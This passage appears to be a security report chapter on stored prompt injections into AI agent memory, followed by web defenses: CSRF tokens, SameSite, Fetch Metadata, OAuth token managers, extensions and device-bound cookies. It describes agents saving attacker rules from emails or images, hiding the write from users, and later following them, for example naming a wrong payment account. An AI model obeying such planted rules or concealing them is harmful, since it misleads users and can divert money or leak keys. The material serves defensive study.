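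Outside text has reached an assistant's stored memory in other set-ups too. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) documents a run of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on GPT-5.4. The user asks the agent to check four unread emails and summarize the important ones. One of them comes from an attacker but looks like a routine note the user sent to themselves. The agent writes the attacker's text into its permanent profile of the user, then leaves this email out of its summary. The write appears only in the agent's log, not in the chat the user sees. This single successful run shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it works. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covers a similar attack described by the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page becomes a stored "fact" that an agent relies on weeks later.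 An attacker may not need to go through the model at all, since researchers have planted an entry in ChatGPT's memory by forging a web request.

The best source for rates is *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In one test, Claude Code, running on Claude Haiku 5.5, ranked the products on a web page. One seller's image contained an instruction to remember to put that seller's product first in future, although the product had the lowest score. The agent saved this instruction in 52.5% of runs. In 40% of all runs, it ranked the product first in a later session, when the page was gone. With an ordinary image in the same place, the figure was 2.5%.

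These findings may be compatible. Gadgil and colleagues suspect that agents treat their instruction files as more privileged than other text. Agents are meant to add to a memory of the user's preferences often, and checking every addition with the user would be tiresome. If that is the explanation, an attacker's best target is the storage that the agent edits most readily, which many assistants load automatically in later sessions.

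### After the agent has saved the rule

Wang, Feng and colleagues' main experiment measures how a saved rule affects an agent's later decisions. They ran 288 cases three times on each of four combinations of agent and model. In two thirds of the cases, the rule came from a document, and the user's task asked the agent to adopt the document's working conventions. It is therefore unsurprising that the agents saved the rule in 75% to 92% of these runs. The researchers then removed the document and opened a new session with a routine task. Where a rule had been saved, it changed the agent's decision in 59% to 76% of runs, depending on the combination.

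In one case the user asks for a summary of an approved expense, and a saved rule replaces the account that should receive the money. The summary is complete and well organised but names the wrong account. Averaged over the four combinations, in 55.7% of the runs with a saved rule the agent followed the attacker's rule, finished the user's task and showed no odd behavior such as going in circles. A user who judges the assistant by whether it did the job would have no reason to look further. No money moved in these tests, which scored only what the agent wrote.

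Agents follow saved rules somewhat less often after doing other work, but the decline is slow. Wang, Feng and colleagues tested two versions of Claude Code immediately after the agent saved a rule and again after four unrelated sessions. Among the runs that had saved the rule, the share that followed it fell from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A few runs that ignored the rule at first followed it later.

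A model may also recognise an attack and leave it in the user's files. Gadgil and colleagues planted three rules in the files of a fictional software engineer: add code that prints the user's private key, install an outdated package with known security holes, and recommend a particular credit card. Claude Opus 4.7 never followed the key rule, but after a coding task, an unrelated task and a second coding task, the rule was still in the files in all ten trials. The model also spotted and ignored the credit card rule, but only asked the user whether to delete it, so the rule usually survived. A later session may use a weaker model that follows these rules, for instance because the user has reached a usage limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the key rule in 80% of single-session trials.

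GPT-5.2 rarely installed the outdated package, but in one of the documented cases it copied the instruction to install it from a reference file into the file that Codex loads at the start of every session. In Xie and colleagues' terms, this moved the instruction from storage that may not reach the model to storage that always does.

The three studies disagree about how easily preferences can be changed. Xie and colleagues found this very hard, but GPT-5.5 recommended the planted credit card in all ten single-session trials, while Opus 4.7 never did, even though the engineer's own files included an instruction to stay neutral between brands. In the *MemHarmBench* tests, saved rules that favoured a low-scoring product often changed the ranking. The 6.8% figure therefore probably reflects the particular models and instructions tested rather than a general limit on what a stored injection can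 do.

### Scheduled runs

A stored injection has no effect until another session begins, and a scheduled task will start one without the user. A summary scheduled for seven each morning, for example, starts a session every day, whether or not the user remembers asking for it. If the user is asleep at that hour, they can't stop the assistant when it enters an unfamiliar address, or answer when it asks whether to delete a suspicious rule. They later see only the summary, which the assistant wrote. A scheduled task is also stored state, so if an injection gets the assistant to create one, the attacker no longer depends on the user to come back.

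Every run is also another chance for an attack to succeed. Let p be the probability that, in any one run, the assistant meets an injected instruction and follows it. If the runs are independent, the probability that this happens at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the probability p that the model obeys a hostile message in any one run is 1%, the probability that it does so at least once in 90 daily runs is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. For an assistant that runs every hour, the probability exceeds 99.9% after 30 days (720 runs). A p of 1% would result if one run in ten contained a hostile message and the model obeyed only one in ten of those messages.

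| p per run | 90 daily runs | 720 hourly runs (30 days) | 8,760 hourly runs (a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 8.6% | 51% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 6.9% | 58% |

Better models lower p, and Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an outside benchmark for injected instructions. A hundredfold reduction in p cuts the risk over 90 daily runs from 60% to below 1%. But if a user responds to the improvement by letting the assistant run every hour for a year, the risk over that year is again nearly 60%.

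The assumption of independence is doubtful. Hourly runs read mostly the same mailbox, and a model that ignores an email at nine will probably ignore it again at ten. Assistants also differ. Suppose p averages 1% because one assistant in a hundred obeys every injection and the other 99 obey none. A randomly chosen user then has the same 1% risk after 720 runs as after one. However the runs depend on each other, the probability of at least one success is between p and np, or between 1% and 90% for 90 runs at 1%.

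VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the formula, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed, but the measured figure was 78.6%. Presumably the model could handle some of the test scenarios however often the attacker tried.

Dependence between attempts can also raise the risk. An attacker who sees one wording fail can try another, and one run can change the conditions for the next. In Gadgil and colleagues' repeated trials, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the rule about the private key 60% of the time in the first coding session and 100% in the second. The first session had left code in the project that prints the key, and the researchers think the model took this as precedent. For the outdated package, Haiku's rate fell from 80% to 10%, but only because the package was usually already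 installed. The exact percentages mean little, because each comes from ten trials and the same key rule had produced 80% in the single-session test under what should have been the same conditions.

The formula also covers only whether an attack ever succeeds, but with stored state, the date of the first success matters too. Without storage, 90 mornings at 1% produce an average of 0.9 successful injections, each affecting one morning. If every success instead saves a rule that acts that morning and every later one, the probability that the assistant has a saved rule by morning k is 1 − 0.99^k. Summing this over the 90 mornings gives an average of about 31 affected mornings. A real rule would not take effect every time. If later sessions loaded and followed it about 56% of the time, based on the average rates that Xie and colleagues measured, the number would be closer to 17.

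## Checking where a request came from

A mail service cannot tell from a valid session who chose a request, but the browser can also supply evidence of which page the request came from. Websites check this evidence to stop cross-site request forgery (CSRF), and this works well. A browser agent that follows an injected instruction passes all of these checks, but the servers behind the assistant still need them.

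### A forged request

Suppose the user in the mail-and-calendar example visits a hostile page in their own browser, with no assistant involved:

1. The page contains a hidden form addressed to the part of the mail service that creates forwarding rules. The stranger's address is already in it.
2. A script submits the form as soon as the page loads.
3. The browser sends the request to the mail service and attaches the session cookie.
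4. The mail service finds a valid session and creates the rule.

Gmail had a flaw of this kind in 2007. *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) describes an attacker who used it to forward all of one user's mail and then took over the user's domain name, which was possible because the registrar confirmed identity by email. According to a footnote in the paper, the user later repudiated the story, so the flaw is better established than the theft.

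The attacker in this scenario never learns the cookie, so *Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Valsorda, 2025) describes the defender's task as working with browsers to identify authenticated requests that an untrusted source started.

### The secret form token

In the classic defense, the mail service adds a long, random, secret token to every form it serves and rejects any submission without the right one. A hostile page can copy the form's layout, but the same-origin policy prevents it from reading the mail service's page, so it can't learn the token. A correct token shows that whoever prepared the request had access to a page the mail service sent to this user.

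The server must tie the token to the session, since an attacker can open an account and collect valid tokens there. Barth and colleagues describe several ways to do this. One computes the token from the session identifier s and a key k that only the site's servers hold:

token = HMAC(k, s).

HMAC is a function that is easy to compute with the key, but without the key nobody can predict its output or recover s from it. The server recomputes the token for each submission and compares it with the one submitted, so it doesn't have to store a table of tokens.

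Most failures come from how sites use tokens. NoForge, a tool that inserted tokens automatically, also added them to links to other websites, which could then use them to forge requests. It also missed forms that scripts created in the browser, such as Gmail's. Valsorda points out that preventing forgery with a token depends on keeping the token from leaking, and that developers have to remember to include one in every form.

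### Referer and Origin

A server can also check where a request came from by reading the Referer header, which gives the address of the page that started the request, and reject requests from other sites. Requests without the header are harder to handle. Accepting them is unsafe because an attacker can make the browser leave the header out. Facebook's login form had this weakness in 2008. An attacker could route the visitor through a page with an ftp address, from which the major browsers sent no Referer.

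Rejecting requests with a missing or wrong header also blocks honest users. Barth and colleagues measured how many in April 2008 by spending $200 on advertisements on two networks. The advertisements appeared 283,945 times, and each one made the browser send requests to the researchers' servers over both plain HTTP and encrypted HTTPS. The header was missing or wrong for roughly 3–11% of users over HTTP, but only 0.05–0.22% over HTTPS.

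The gap also suggests that network equipment was removing the header, since it can edit HTTP traffic but usually not HTTPS. When the header was missing, scripts on the page could often still read the referring address, so the browser had not withheld it. Removal was more common for requests between different sites, which points to privacy as the motive. A full address can reveal a search query or the name of a confidential project.

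Barth and colleagues proposed the Origin header, which contains only the scheme, host and port. Browsers would send it with POST requests, which forms normally use to change something, but not when someone follows a link. A browser that could not determine the origin would send "null", so the server could tell a hidden origin from a browser too old to send the header. Browsers adopted the header, though according to Valsorda some did not send it with POST requests until about 2020. The header protects a site only if the site makes all its changes through POST.

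### Forged logins

The same paper introduced login CSRF, in which a hostile page submits a site's login form with the attacker's username and password. The visitor then uses the attacker's account instead of their own without noticing. Their searches are saved in a history that the attacker can read. On PayPal, a victim trying to add a credit card to their own account could add it to the attacker's.

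Developers often left login forms without a token because there was no session yet to tie it to. They could create a temporary session before login, or check the Referer or Origin header instead.

This attack could also work on a browser agent without any injected instruction. If a page silently signed the agent's browser into an attacker's file storage account, the agent might carry out the user's genuine request to upload documents and put them in that account.

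### SameSite cookies

The SameSite attribute lets a site tell the browser when to leave a cookie off. It has three settings:

| Setting | Link from another site | POST form on another site | Image or frame on another site |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cookie sent | Cookie sent | Cookie sent |
| Lax | Cookie sent | Cookie withheld | Cookie withheld |
| Strict | Cookie withheld | Cookie withheld | Cookie withheld |

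With Lax or Strict, the forged forwarding request would reach the mail service without a session. The browser checks whether the request came from the same site, which is broader than the same origin because it includes every subdomain. Valsorda warns that an old marketing blog may be much easier to break into than the administration pages that share its domain.

Chrome has supported the SameSite attribute since 2016. In 2020 it began to treat cookies without the attribute as Lax. Google introduced the change in February, withdrew it in April to spare developers during the pandemic, and restored it in July. Khodayari and Pellegrino, in *The State of the SameSite*, followed the 500,000 most popular websites through this period. In March 2021, 80.7% of the sites still did not set the attribute, so their protection depended on the browser's default.

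To find out what the new default broke, the researchers created accounts on 211 of the top 500 sites and recorded 22,992 cross-site requests with cookies that had no setting. They examined three requests from each site by hand, 633 in all. Most site owners had adjusted their cookies by February 2021, when 120 of the 633 requests (19%) no longer worked. Of these failures, 93 involved advertising or tracking. One involved single sign-on, which lets a user log in to one company's site with an account from another.

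Lax also depends on the convention that following a link doesn't change data. Links use GET requests, and many sites let GET requests change data. Khodayari and Pellegrino looked for forms with secret tokens on the 1,000 most popular sites, treating a token as a sign that the form changes something. Of the 6,951 requests they found, 721 used GET.

They then tested 602 of the POST requests by sending each one as a GET request, with the form's fields moved into the address. Nine requests (1.5%), on six sites, were open to forgery. For example, an attacker could alter invoices on PayPal or edit a user's watchlist on IMDb. Because the researchers had selected forms with tokens, two defenses had failed on each of the nine. The 1.5% is only a rough estimate, because the paper describes drawing one request per site, which is inconsistent with finding nine vulnerable requests on six sites.

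### Chrome's two-minute exception

In some single sign-on systems, the login provider returns the user to the original site with a cross-site POST request. Lax would withhold the site's cookie from that request and break the login. Chrome therefore makes an exception, called "Lax + POST", for cookies with no SameSite setting. For two minutes after a site sets such a cookie, Chrome still sends it with cross-site POST requests that open a full page. The exception does not apply to cookies that a site explicitly sets to Lax.

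Willison's *Exploring the SameSite cookie attribute for preventing CSRF* describes how the dating site OkCupid was open to forged forms for two minutes after setting its login cookie, which can be long enough for an attack. An attacker may also be able to restart the two minutes. A hostile page can open a browser window that sends the visitor through single sign-on again, and the target site then sets a fresh cookie. Khodayari and Pellegrino found that six of 13 login providers, including Google, Facebook and Microsoft, allowed this without any action by the user. About 49% of the top 10,000 sites used at least one of the six. An attacker might be able to restart the two minutes on those sites, but many would still have had tokens or an explicit SameSite setting to stop the forgery.

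The Chromium Blog (2020) introduced the exception as a temporary mitigation for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. In July 2026, Chromium's *SameSite Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* still listed it as temporary and due for removal. Chromium's 2025 source code sets the limit at two minutes in the file *cookie_constants.cc*. The IETF's *Cookies* (2021), a draft of the cookie standard, also includes the exception as optional behavior. Bingler, West and Wilander were still revising that draft in August 2026 (*Cookies*, 2026).

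Mozilla's *Enable sameSite=lax by default* records that Firefox's developers made Lax the default in version 96, withdrew it because too many sites broke, and later closed the project. Firefox still treats a cookie with no SameSite setting as None. Frederik Braun of Mozilla, quoted by Willison (2024), explained that Mozilla could not ship the default without the two-minute exception, but that the exception still allowed many of the attacks the default was meant to stop.

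A safe default is valuable because most developers never choose a setting. But if the default breaks things, people will look for the quickest way around it. PortSwigger, a web security company, reports that some sites responded to Chrome's change by turning SameSite off for all their cookies, including sensitive ones. Valsorda recommends a narrow bypass for the few requests that need one, such as a particular sign-on address. Vendors of assistants face a similar choice when users complain about confirmation prompts. Exempting one named task would keep the prompts for everything else.

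### Fetch Metadata

The newest check is also the simplest for developers. Browsers now attach a header called Sec-Fetch-Site, which describes the relation between the page that started a request and the server receiving it. Its value is "same-origin", "same-site", "cross-site" or "none", the last for requests the user started directly, for instance from a bookmark. Valsorda recommends the following rules:

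1. Accept GET requests and others that should not change anything.
2. Accept requests from origins that the site has listed as trusted.
3. If Sec-Fetch-Site is present, accept "same-origin" and "none" and reject the rest.
4. If both Sec-Fetch-Site and Origin are missing, accept the request, because it did not come from a modern browser.
5. Otherwise, accept it only if the host in the Origin header matches the host the request was sent to.

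All major browsers have sent the header since 2023, and developers can apply these rules without changing their forms. The programming language Go added the rules to its standard library in 2025, and Willison replaced form tokens with the header in the data-publishing tool Datasette in 2026. Lock reports in *Understanding the Fetch Metadata HTTP headers* that Microsoft's .NET 11 will also use the header.

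Browsers send the header only to HTTPS addresses and to the user's own machine. The first rule also leaves a site exposed if any of its GET requests change something. Edwards, in *A modern approach to preventing CSRF in Go*, advises against relying on Go's version alone.

### The real page and the real form

Suppose the day 3 email tells the assistant to create a forwarding rule. The assistant opens the mail service's settings page, types the stranger's address and clicks "Save". The next table compares the evidence the mail service receives in this case with the evidence it receives from the hidden form.

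| Check | Hidden form on a hostile page | Agent on the mail service's page |
|---|---|---|
| Form token | Missing or wrong | Correct |
| Referer | Hostile site, or missing | Mail service |
| Origin | Hostile site, or "null" | Mail service |
| Session cookie set to Lax | Withheld | Sent |
| Sec-Fetch-Site | "cross-site" | "same-origin" |

Every entry in the right-hand column is accurate. The request did come from the mail service's own page, which contained a fresh token because the agent had just loaded it. The stranger influenced the model earlier, when it read the email, and these checks don't cover why someone filled in a form.

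A browser could add a header to show that an agent was operating it, and a service might then treat its requests more cautiously. But the header would be the same whether the user had asked for a forwarding rule or the agent was following instructions in an email. To tell the two apart, someone would have to compare the request with the user's task.

Calls through the connector would also pass under the fourth rule, since no web page is involved. Valsorda notes that such traffic generally needs no CSRF protection, because an attacker can't use a browser's cookies to forge it.

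Links are a further problem on sites that let GET requests change data. An email can contain a link that changes a setting on the mail service. If the agent follows it, the browser sends Lax cookies with the request, and the header rules accept the request because they accept any GET. If the agent instead copies the link into the address bar, the browser will probably report "none", as if the user had typed it.

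Sites should keep these checks even though agents can pass them, because the checks force an attacker to persuade the model to go to the real page and fill in the form. Without them, the attacker would only need to get the agent to open a hostile page, and a script there would send the request however well the model resisted injection.

### Forging an entry in ChatGPT's memory

An assistant is itself a web service, with addresses for saving memories, changing settings and connecting accounts. In October 2025 the security company LayerX reported that an attacker could forge a request to one of them:

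1. The user is signed in to ChatGPT in a browser.
2. The user follows a link to a malicious page.
3. The page makes the browser send a forged request to ChatGPT, with the user's credentials attached.
4. The request writes hidden instructions into ChatGPT's memory.
5. ChatGPT uses them in a later conversation.

In LayerX's demonstration, the user later asked for help with a program, and ChatGPT added code that fetched a script from the attacker's server. ChatGPT displayed a warning, but LayerX considered it easy to miss. Because the memory is tied to the account, the planted text is present in every browser and device where the user signs in.

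LayerX, which sells browser security, withheld the technical details, so outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT lacked a check or the researchers bypassed one. LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI, but OpenAI's response is unclear.

The mechanism is plausible in any case. In most of the memory attacks in the previous section, the model read some text and saved it. Here the browser writes to the memory directly, so even a model that refused every injected instruction couldn't refuse this one, because it would only read the text later, as one of its own notes.

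In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) describe a similar hypothetical scenario, which they did not test. A forged request saves the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet as the institution's "verified" payment address. Nothing happens until the user asks for payment instructions, perhaps weeks later.

They recommend that vendors treat every write to memory as a sensitive change. The server should check form tokens and origins, restrict its cookies and ask the user to confirm important entries. It should also record where each entry came from, so that the model can distinguish entries the user approved from those added without approval. Ordinary CSRF checks are fully effective here because the memory server has to check whether its own page sent the request, which is what they were built to do.

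### Connecting an account to an agent

Account connections need a similar check, and several platforms have got it wrong. Many agent developers hand the OAuth steps to a token manager, a separate service that stores the tokens for many agents. *Back to the Future*, a talk by Luo, Wang and colleagues at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, showed how this arrangement revived attacks that the OAuth standards had already addressed.

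One of these is session fixation, in which the victim completes a login or approval that the attacker started:

1. The attacker signs in to an agent and asks to connect a Dropbox account. The token manager creates a connection in the attacker's name and returns a link to Dropbox's approval page.
2. The attacker sends this link to the victim.
3. The victim opens it and approves the request on Dropbox's real page. Dropbox may skip the question if the victim has approved the same application before.
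4. The token manager receives the victim's token and stores it under the attacker's connection.
5. The attacker asks the agent for files and gets the victim's.

Login CSRF puts the victim into the attacker's account, whereas this attack gives the attacker's agent access to the victim's.

In ordinary OAuth, the application ties a random value called "state" to the user's session before it sends the browser to the approval page, and checks the value when the browser returns. A separate token manager receives the returning browser but has no way to identify who is signed in to the agent. To confirm that the same person started and finished the connection, the token manager sends the browser on to the agent's own server after approval. That server looks up the signed-in user and reports back.

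This is harder when people use the agent inside a chat app such as Slack or Telegram, because the browser can't easily return to the conversation. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, has the user copy a PIN into the chat instead. Five of the seven services in the researchers' results were open to session fixation. By the time of the talk, two of the five had fixed the problem and a third was working on it. The two unaffected services belonged to Microsoft, which had published advice about the attack in 2018.

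The remedy can introduce a new flaw. If the token manager does not check the address it redirects the browser to, an attacker can replace that address with their own and receive the login code. Luo and colleagues found this flaw in two Microsoft products and could use it in one of them to steal Outlook emails. Microsoft has fixed both.

They also found two kinds of confused deputy. In three cases, a token manager used a single application identity for many agents. The outside service therefore treated a user's approval of one agent as approval of them all, so a malicious agent could obtain access without the user being asked again. In six other cases, a malicious agent could make the token manager send it a code that belonged to a different agent.

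Copilot Studio was one of those six. The researchers set up an agent that only one company's employees could use. If an employee clicked an outsider's link, the login code went to the outsider, who could then sign in as the employee and use any data and tools the agent offered. Microsoft has also fixed this. The remedies are to give each agent its own identity and each tool its own return address.

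The talk reported 16 vulnerable cases. Every service in the results had at least one, so the number doesn't show how common such flaws are across platforms in general. None of the attacks needed to fool a language model. A careful user who connected only trustworthy agents could still lose an account through a token manager they had never heard of.

### Commands from browser extensions

A browser extension is a small program that a user installs, for instance to block advertisements or check spelling. Many have permission to read and change the pages the user visits. An extension with access to an assistant's website can type a request into the chat box and press "Send". The vendor's server then receives the request from its own page, with the right token and origin, just as the mail service did from the hijacked agent.

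SameSite doesn't help against extensions either. Since version 79, Chromium has treated a request from an extension as same-site if the extension has permission for the page, even though the extension has its own address and would otherwise count as cross-site to every website.

CSRF researchers knew about this limit. Barth and colleagues excluded attackers who can run scripts inside the honest site, since checking which page sent a request cannot detect them. On an ordinary website, the damage from such an attack was mostly confined to that site. But an extension that can write to an assistant's chat box may reach the user's mail, calendar and files by typing one sentence, even though it has no permission to access any of them.

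The underlying mistake is failing to authenticate the sender. An assistant built into the browser or installed as an extension may accept any command that comes from a page on its vendor's domain. But several programs may be running scripts in that page, and the domain doesn't show which one sent the command. When one extension messages another directly, Chrome identifies the sender, so an assistant installed as an extension can refuse messages from extensions it doesn't recognize. It can't do this if the other extension writes its command into the vendor's page and the page passes it on. A safer design would accept commands only from a panel that other extensions can't alter.

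## Binding a credential to a device

Checks on where a request came from assume that the session cookie is still in the user's browser. Someone who copies the cookie to another computer can load the service's real pages there and pass those checks until the cookie expires or the service cancels it. A stolen OAuth token works the same way. Device binding prevents this by tying the credential to a private key that stays on one device.

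### How thieves get cookies

Attackers usually steal credentials with an infostealer, a malicious program that collects them from the computer it runs on. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes how a user accidentally downloads an infostealer, which then sends the browser's cookies to the attacker's server or waits for the user to log in to more accounts. Criminals then bundle and sell access to the accounts.

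A browser must be able to read its own cookies, and on a desktop computer malware can generally read whatever the browser can. Ackerman and colleagues conclude that software alone cannot reliably prevent cookie theft on any operating system. Services therefore used to look for signs of theft afterwards, but persistent attackers often evaded detection.

### Proving possession of a key

A service can instead ask the browser to prove that it holds a secret which it never sends. The browser creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key *sk* and gives the service the public key *pk*. To test the browser, the service sends a random value, called a challenge. The browser puts the challenge into a message *m* and signs it:

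σ = Sign(sk, m).

The service accepts if Verify(pk, m, σ) is true. Nobody can feasibly produce the signature σ without *sk*, and a recorded signature is useless because the next challenge will be different.

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a draft web standard edited by Google engineers, applies this to cookies. On Windows, Chrome keeps the private key in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that signs messages but doesn't release the key. If the mail service in the running example adopted DBSC, with the ten-minute cookie that Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, uses as an illustration, it would work as follows:

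1. The user signs in. The mail service's response includes a header that asks the browser to start a bound session.
2. The browser creates a key pair for this session and sends the public key to the service, in a message signed with the private key.
3. The service stores the public key with the session and replaces its long-lived cookie with one that lasts ten minutes.
4. The browser attaches this cookie to requests as usual.
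5. After the cookie expires, the browser holds back its next request and asks the service for a new cookie.
6. The service sends a challenge. The browser has the chip sign it, together with the session's identifier and the address the answer is going to.
7. The service checks the signature and issues another ten-minute cookie, and the browser releases the request.

A thief who copies the bound mail cookie can use it for at most ten minutes, compared with eleven days for an ordinary one copied on day 3.

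Signing every request would remove even those ten minutes, but it would be slow. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials explainer* gives a median of 200 milliseconds for one TPM signature, so a page that needs 100 requests would take 20 seconds if the chip signed them one after another. With a cookie that lasts L minutes, the browser needs about 60/L signatures an hour. A thief can use a stolen cookie for at most L minutes, or L/2 on average if the theft happens at a random time.

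### What malware can still do

Malware that remains on the computer can collect each new cookie as it arrives or request signatures from the chip. The protocol's designers accept this. They aim to force thieves to work from the victim's computer, where they are easier to detect, and to end their access once someone removes the malware.

W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), the first public draft of the standard, also doesn't claim to protect against malware that is already present when the session starts, since the malware could register a key that the attacker controls. Single sign-on makes this attack easier. Most login providers don't ask a signed-in user for a password again, so malware could silently start a new session at another site and register its own key there. To prevent this, the draft makes the new session use the same key as the session at the login provider.

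A site can also weaken the protection by keeping a long-lived cookie as a fallback, since Chrome sends the request without the short-lived cookie if the chip is busy or the refresh fails. An infostealer can copy the long-lived cookie too. Rubery suggests using it only to issue new short-lived cookies and requiring a short-lived cookie for sensitive operations.

### The 2026 rollout

Google announced DBSC in April 2024 and tested it with outside websites in two trials. Microsoft ran its own trial in the Edge browser, and its *Device Bound Session Credentials* gives October 2025 as the planned end date. Google's announcements differ on which version of Chrome first made DBSC publicly available. Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* gives Chrome 145, while Ackerman and colleagues give Chrome 146. The difference may reflect a gradual release, since the release notes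 quoted in Helme's *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* describe a staged rollout from version 145 on Windows and from 147 on Macs.

On May 28, Google Workspace's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced that Google had turned the protection on by default in Chrome on Windows for business customers and personal Google accounts. Administrators can't turn it off. Other browser makers have been slower to commit. In February, Chromestatus's *Intent to Ship* (2026) listed "no signal" from the developers of the engines behind Firefox and Safari.

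Google's evidence that DBSC works is one sentence in the April post by Ackerman and colleagues, which reports "a significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions since the launch of an early version. The post gives no figure and doesn't explain how Google measured theft or what it compared. The mechanism makes a reduction very plausible, but the size of the reduction matters to a site deciding whether to implement DBSC. Protected users may also differ from others, for instance by having newer computers, and thieves may have moved on to unprotected accounts. Google could publish a better comparison, since Helme found his own Mac in a control group for which Chrome had switched off the service that creates the keys.

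*We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* (Helme, 2026) gives the best public adoption figure. Report URI, a small web security service, offered DBSC to 1% of logins on July 25 and to all of them on September 1. Three weeks later, 67.7% of its active sessions were bound. Helme warns that most of Report URI's users are developers and security professionals, whose browsers are probably not typical. The figure measures browser support for DBSC, not the number of thefts it prevented.

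### Why Token Binding failed

Engineers had tried to bind cookies before. The Internet Engineering Task Force published Token Binding as three standards, RFC 8471 to 8473, in October 2018. By then Google had announced it was removing support from Chrome.

Token Binding worked in TLS, the layer that encrypts web connections. As Popov, Nystroem and colleagues (2018) describe in *Token Binding over HTTP*, the browser and server agreed to use Token Binding when they set up the connection. The browser then sent a header containing a signature tied to that connection with every request. The server put an identifier for the browser's key into the cookie, and later rejected the cookie if it arrived over a connection with a different key.

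At many companies, however, a proxy at the edge of the network decrypts traffic before passing it to the application. The proxy would have had to check the signature and forward the key's identifier, and the application would have had to compare that identifier with the cookie. A site therefore had to change its encryption software, its proxies and its login code to gain any protection.

On August 1, Harper (2018) announced in *Intent to Remove* that Chrome would remove the feature. It had been available for over two years, but only to people who turned on a hidden setting, and Chrome had attempted it on fewer than 0.01% of encrypted requests. Harper later said the main reasons were that it added little security, took a lot of work to maintain and risked breaking websites. Developers' tools for copying or intercepting requests depended on cookies that work anywhere. Harper also wrote that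 malware on the user's computer was outside Chrome's threat model.

Almost all the replies were against removal. Brian Campbell of Ping Identity, which sells login systems, argued that usage of a hidden setting for a draft standard was a poor measure of demand. Harper agreed, but said few outside developers had asked for the feature. Security staff at large companies said they had been waiting for the standard to become final before adopting it. David Waite, also of Ping Identity, objected to Harper's suggestion that sites use TLS client certificates instead, because browsers make people install and choose certificates by hand.

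The disagreement over malware turned out to matter most, because much of the case for binding cookies disappears if infostealers are out of scope. Eight years later, Google's case for DBSC begins with infostealers. Suitable hardware has also become more common because Windows 11, released in 2021, requires a TPM, but W3C's explainer estimates that only about 60% of Chrome's Windows users could get the protection, though the share was growing.

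### Mutual TLS and DPoP

Mutual TLS (RFC 8705) is one of two other standards that bind OAuth tokens. The application presents its own certificate when it opens a connection, and the service accepts the access token only from the holder of that certificate. Weeden and Ho (2025), in *DBSC/DPOP as Complementary Technologies to FIDO Authentication*, note that open banking systems may use mutual TLS but that it suits mobile apps poorly. It seems better suited to a connector on a vendor's server, because the vendor can manage the certificate without involving the user.

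DPoP (RFC 9449), short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, puts the proof in the request instead of the encrypted connection. The application creates a key pair for each grant and proves that it holds the private key when it exchanges the one-time code for tokens. It then adds a newly signed proof to every call. Applications that can't keep a secret, such as mobile apps, must also send a signed proof when they use a refresh token. Every service that accepts the tokens must check both the token and the proof, but proxies need no special support. In 2020 Waite called DPoP inferior to both mutual TLS and Token Binding, but the best option that browsers allowed.

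| Method | What it binds | When the client proves possession | What must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Binding | Cookies and OAuth tokens | On each connection, with a header on every request | Browser, encryption software, proxies, application |
| Mutual TLS | OAuth access tokens | When a connection opens | Application, and the services' TLS and token checks |
| DPoP | OAuth access and refresh tokens | On every call | Application, and every service that accepts the token |
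| DBSC | Cookies | When a short-lived cookie expires | Browser, login response, two new addresses on the site |

DBSC was easier to adopt because it left the cookie in place. The rest of the site still checks a cookie, and a browser without support ignores the new header and continues with an ordinary session. Report URI went from first code to full rollout in less than four months. *Experimental support for Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) in ASP.NET Core* (Lock, 2026) reports that Microsoft's web framework now has experimental support, which could spare other sites much of that work.

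A stolen cookie still works on any device for a few minutes, which Token Binding would have prevented. This seems acceptable, since a defense that limits a thief to ten minutes on most accounts prevents more theft than a perfect one that hardly anyone uses. The history doesn't prove that the simpler design led to wider adoption, because Chrome never turned Token Binding on by default. Token Binding also had a fallback for browsers that didn't support it, so a fallback alone isn't enough to get a defense adopted. Each site also needs to benefit from adopting it before other sites do.

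Some reviewers think DBSC gave up too much. The W3C's architecture group preferred a lower-level design in which sites decide when to ask for proof. Jeffrey Yasskin, summarizing the group's view in the Chromestatus thread, said it predicted that tailoring DBSC to current partners would make it harder to adapt later. Arnar Birgisson of Google replied that large sites with many teams, and small sites built on third-party frameworks, could not make the changes the alternative required.

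### Why a bound session doesn't stop an injected instruction

Suppose the mail service has adopted DBSC and the assistant's browser holds the key. By seven in the morning, the previous day's short-lived cookie has expired, so the browser signs a challenge, receives a new cookie and opens the inbox. If the model then follows the instructions in the stranger's email, the mail service has good evidence that the request came from the device where the user signed in. As with an ordinary cookie, it has no evidence of who chose the request.

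The proof also doesn't show that anyone is present. WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys, expects the user to take part in signing in. DBSC has to sign silently because people would not put up with touching a fingerprint reader every ten minutes. An assistant can therefore keep a bound session going while its user sleeps.

Binding does help if the injected instruction is to steal the credential. An agent with access to the user's files might follow a page's instruction to upload the browser's cookie store. The attacker could then use the accounts from anywhere for days or weeks if the cookies were ordinary, but only for minutes if they were bound. An agent that can run programs on the computer is more dangerous, because the attacker could have it request signatures from the chip, as resident malware can.

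### Context.ai and Vercel

Connectors store many users' tokens in one place, so a break-in at the vendor can expose all of them, as the Salesloft Drift breach did. A 2026 incident that began at Context.ai, which makes AI agents for office work, is a harder test of whether binding would help.

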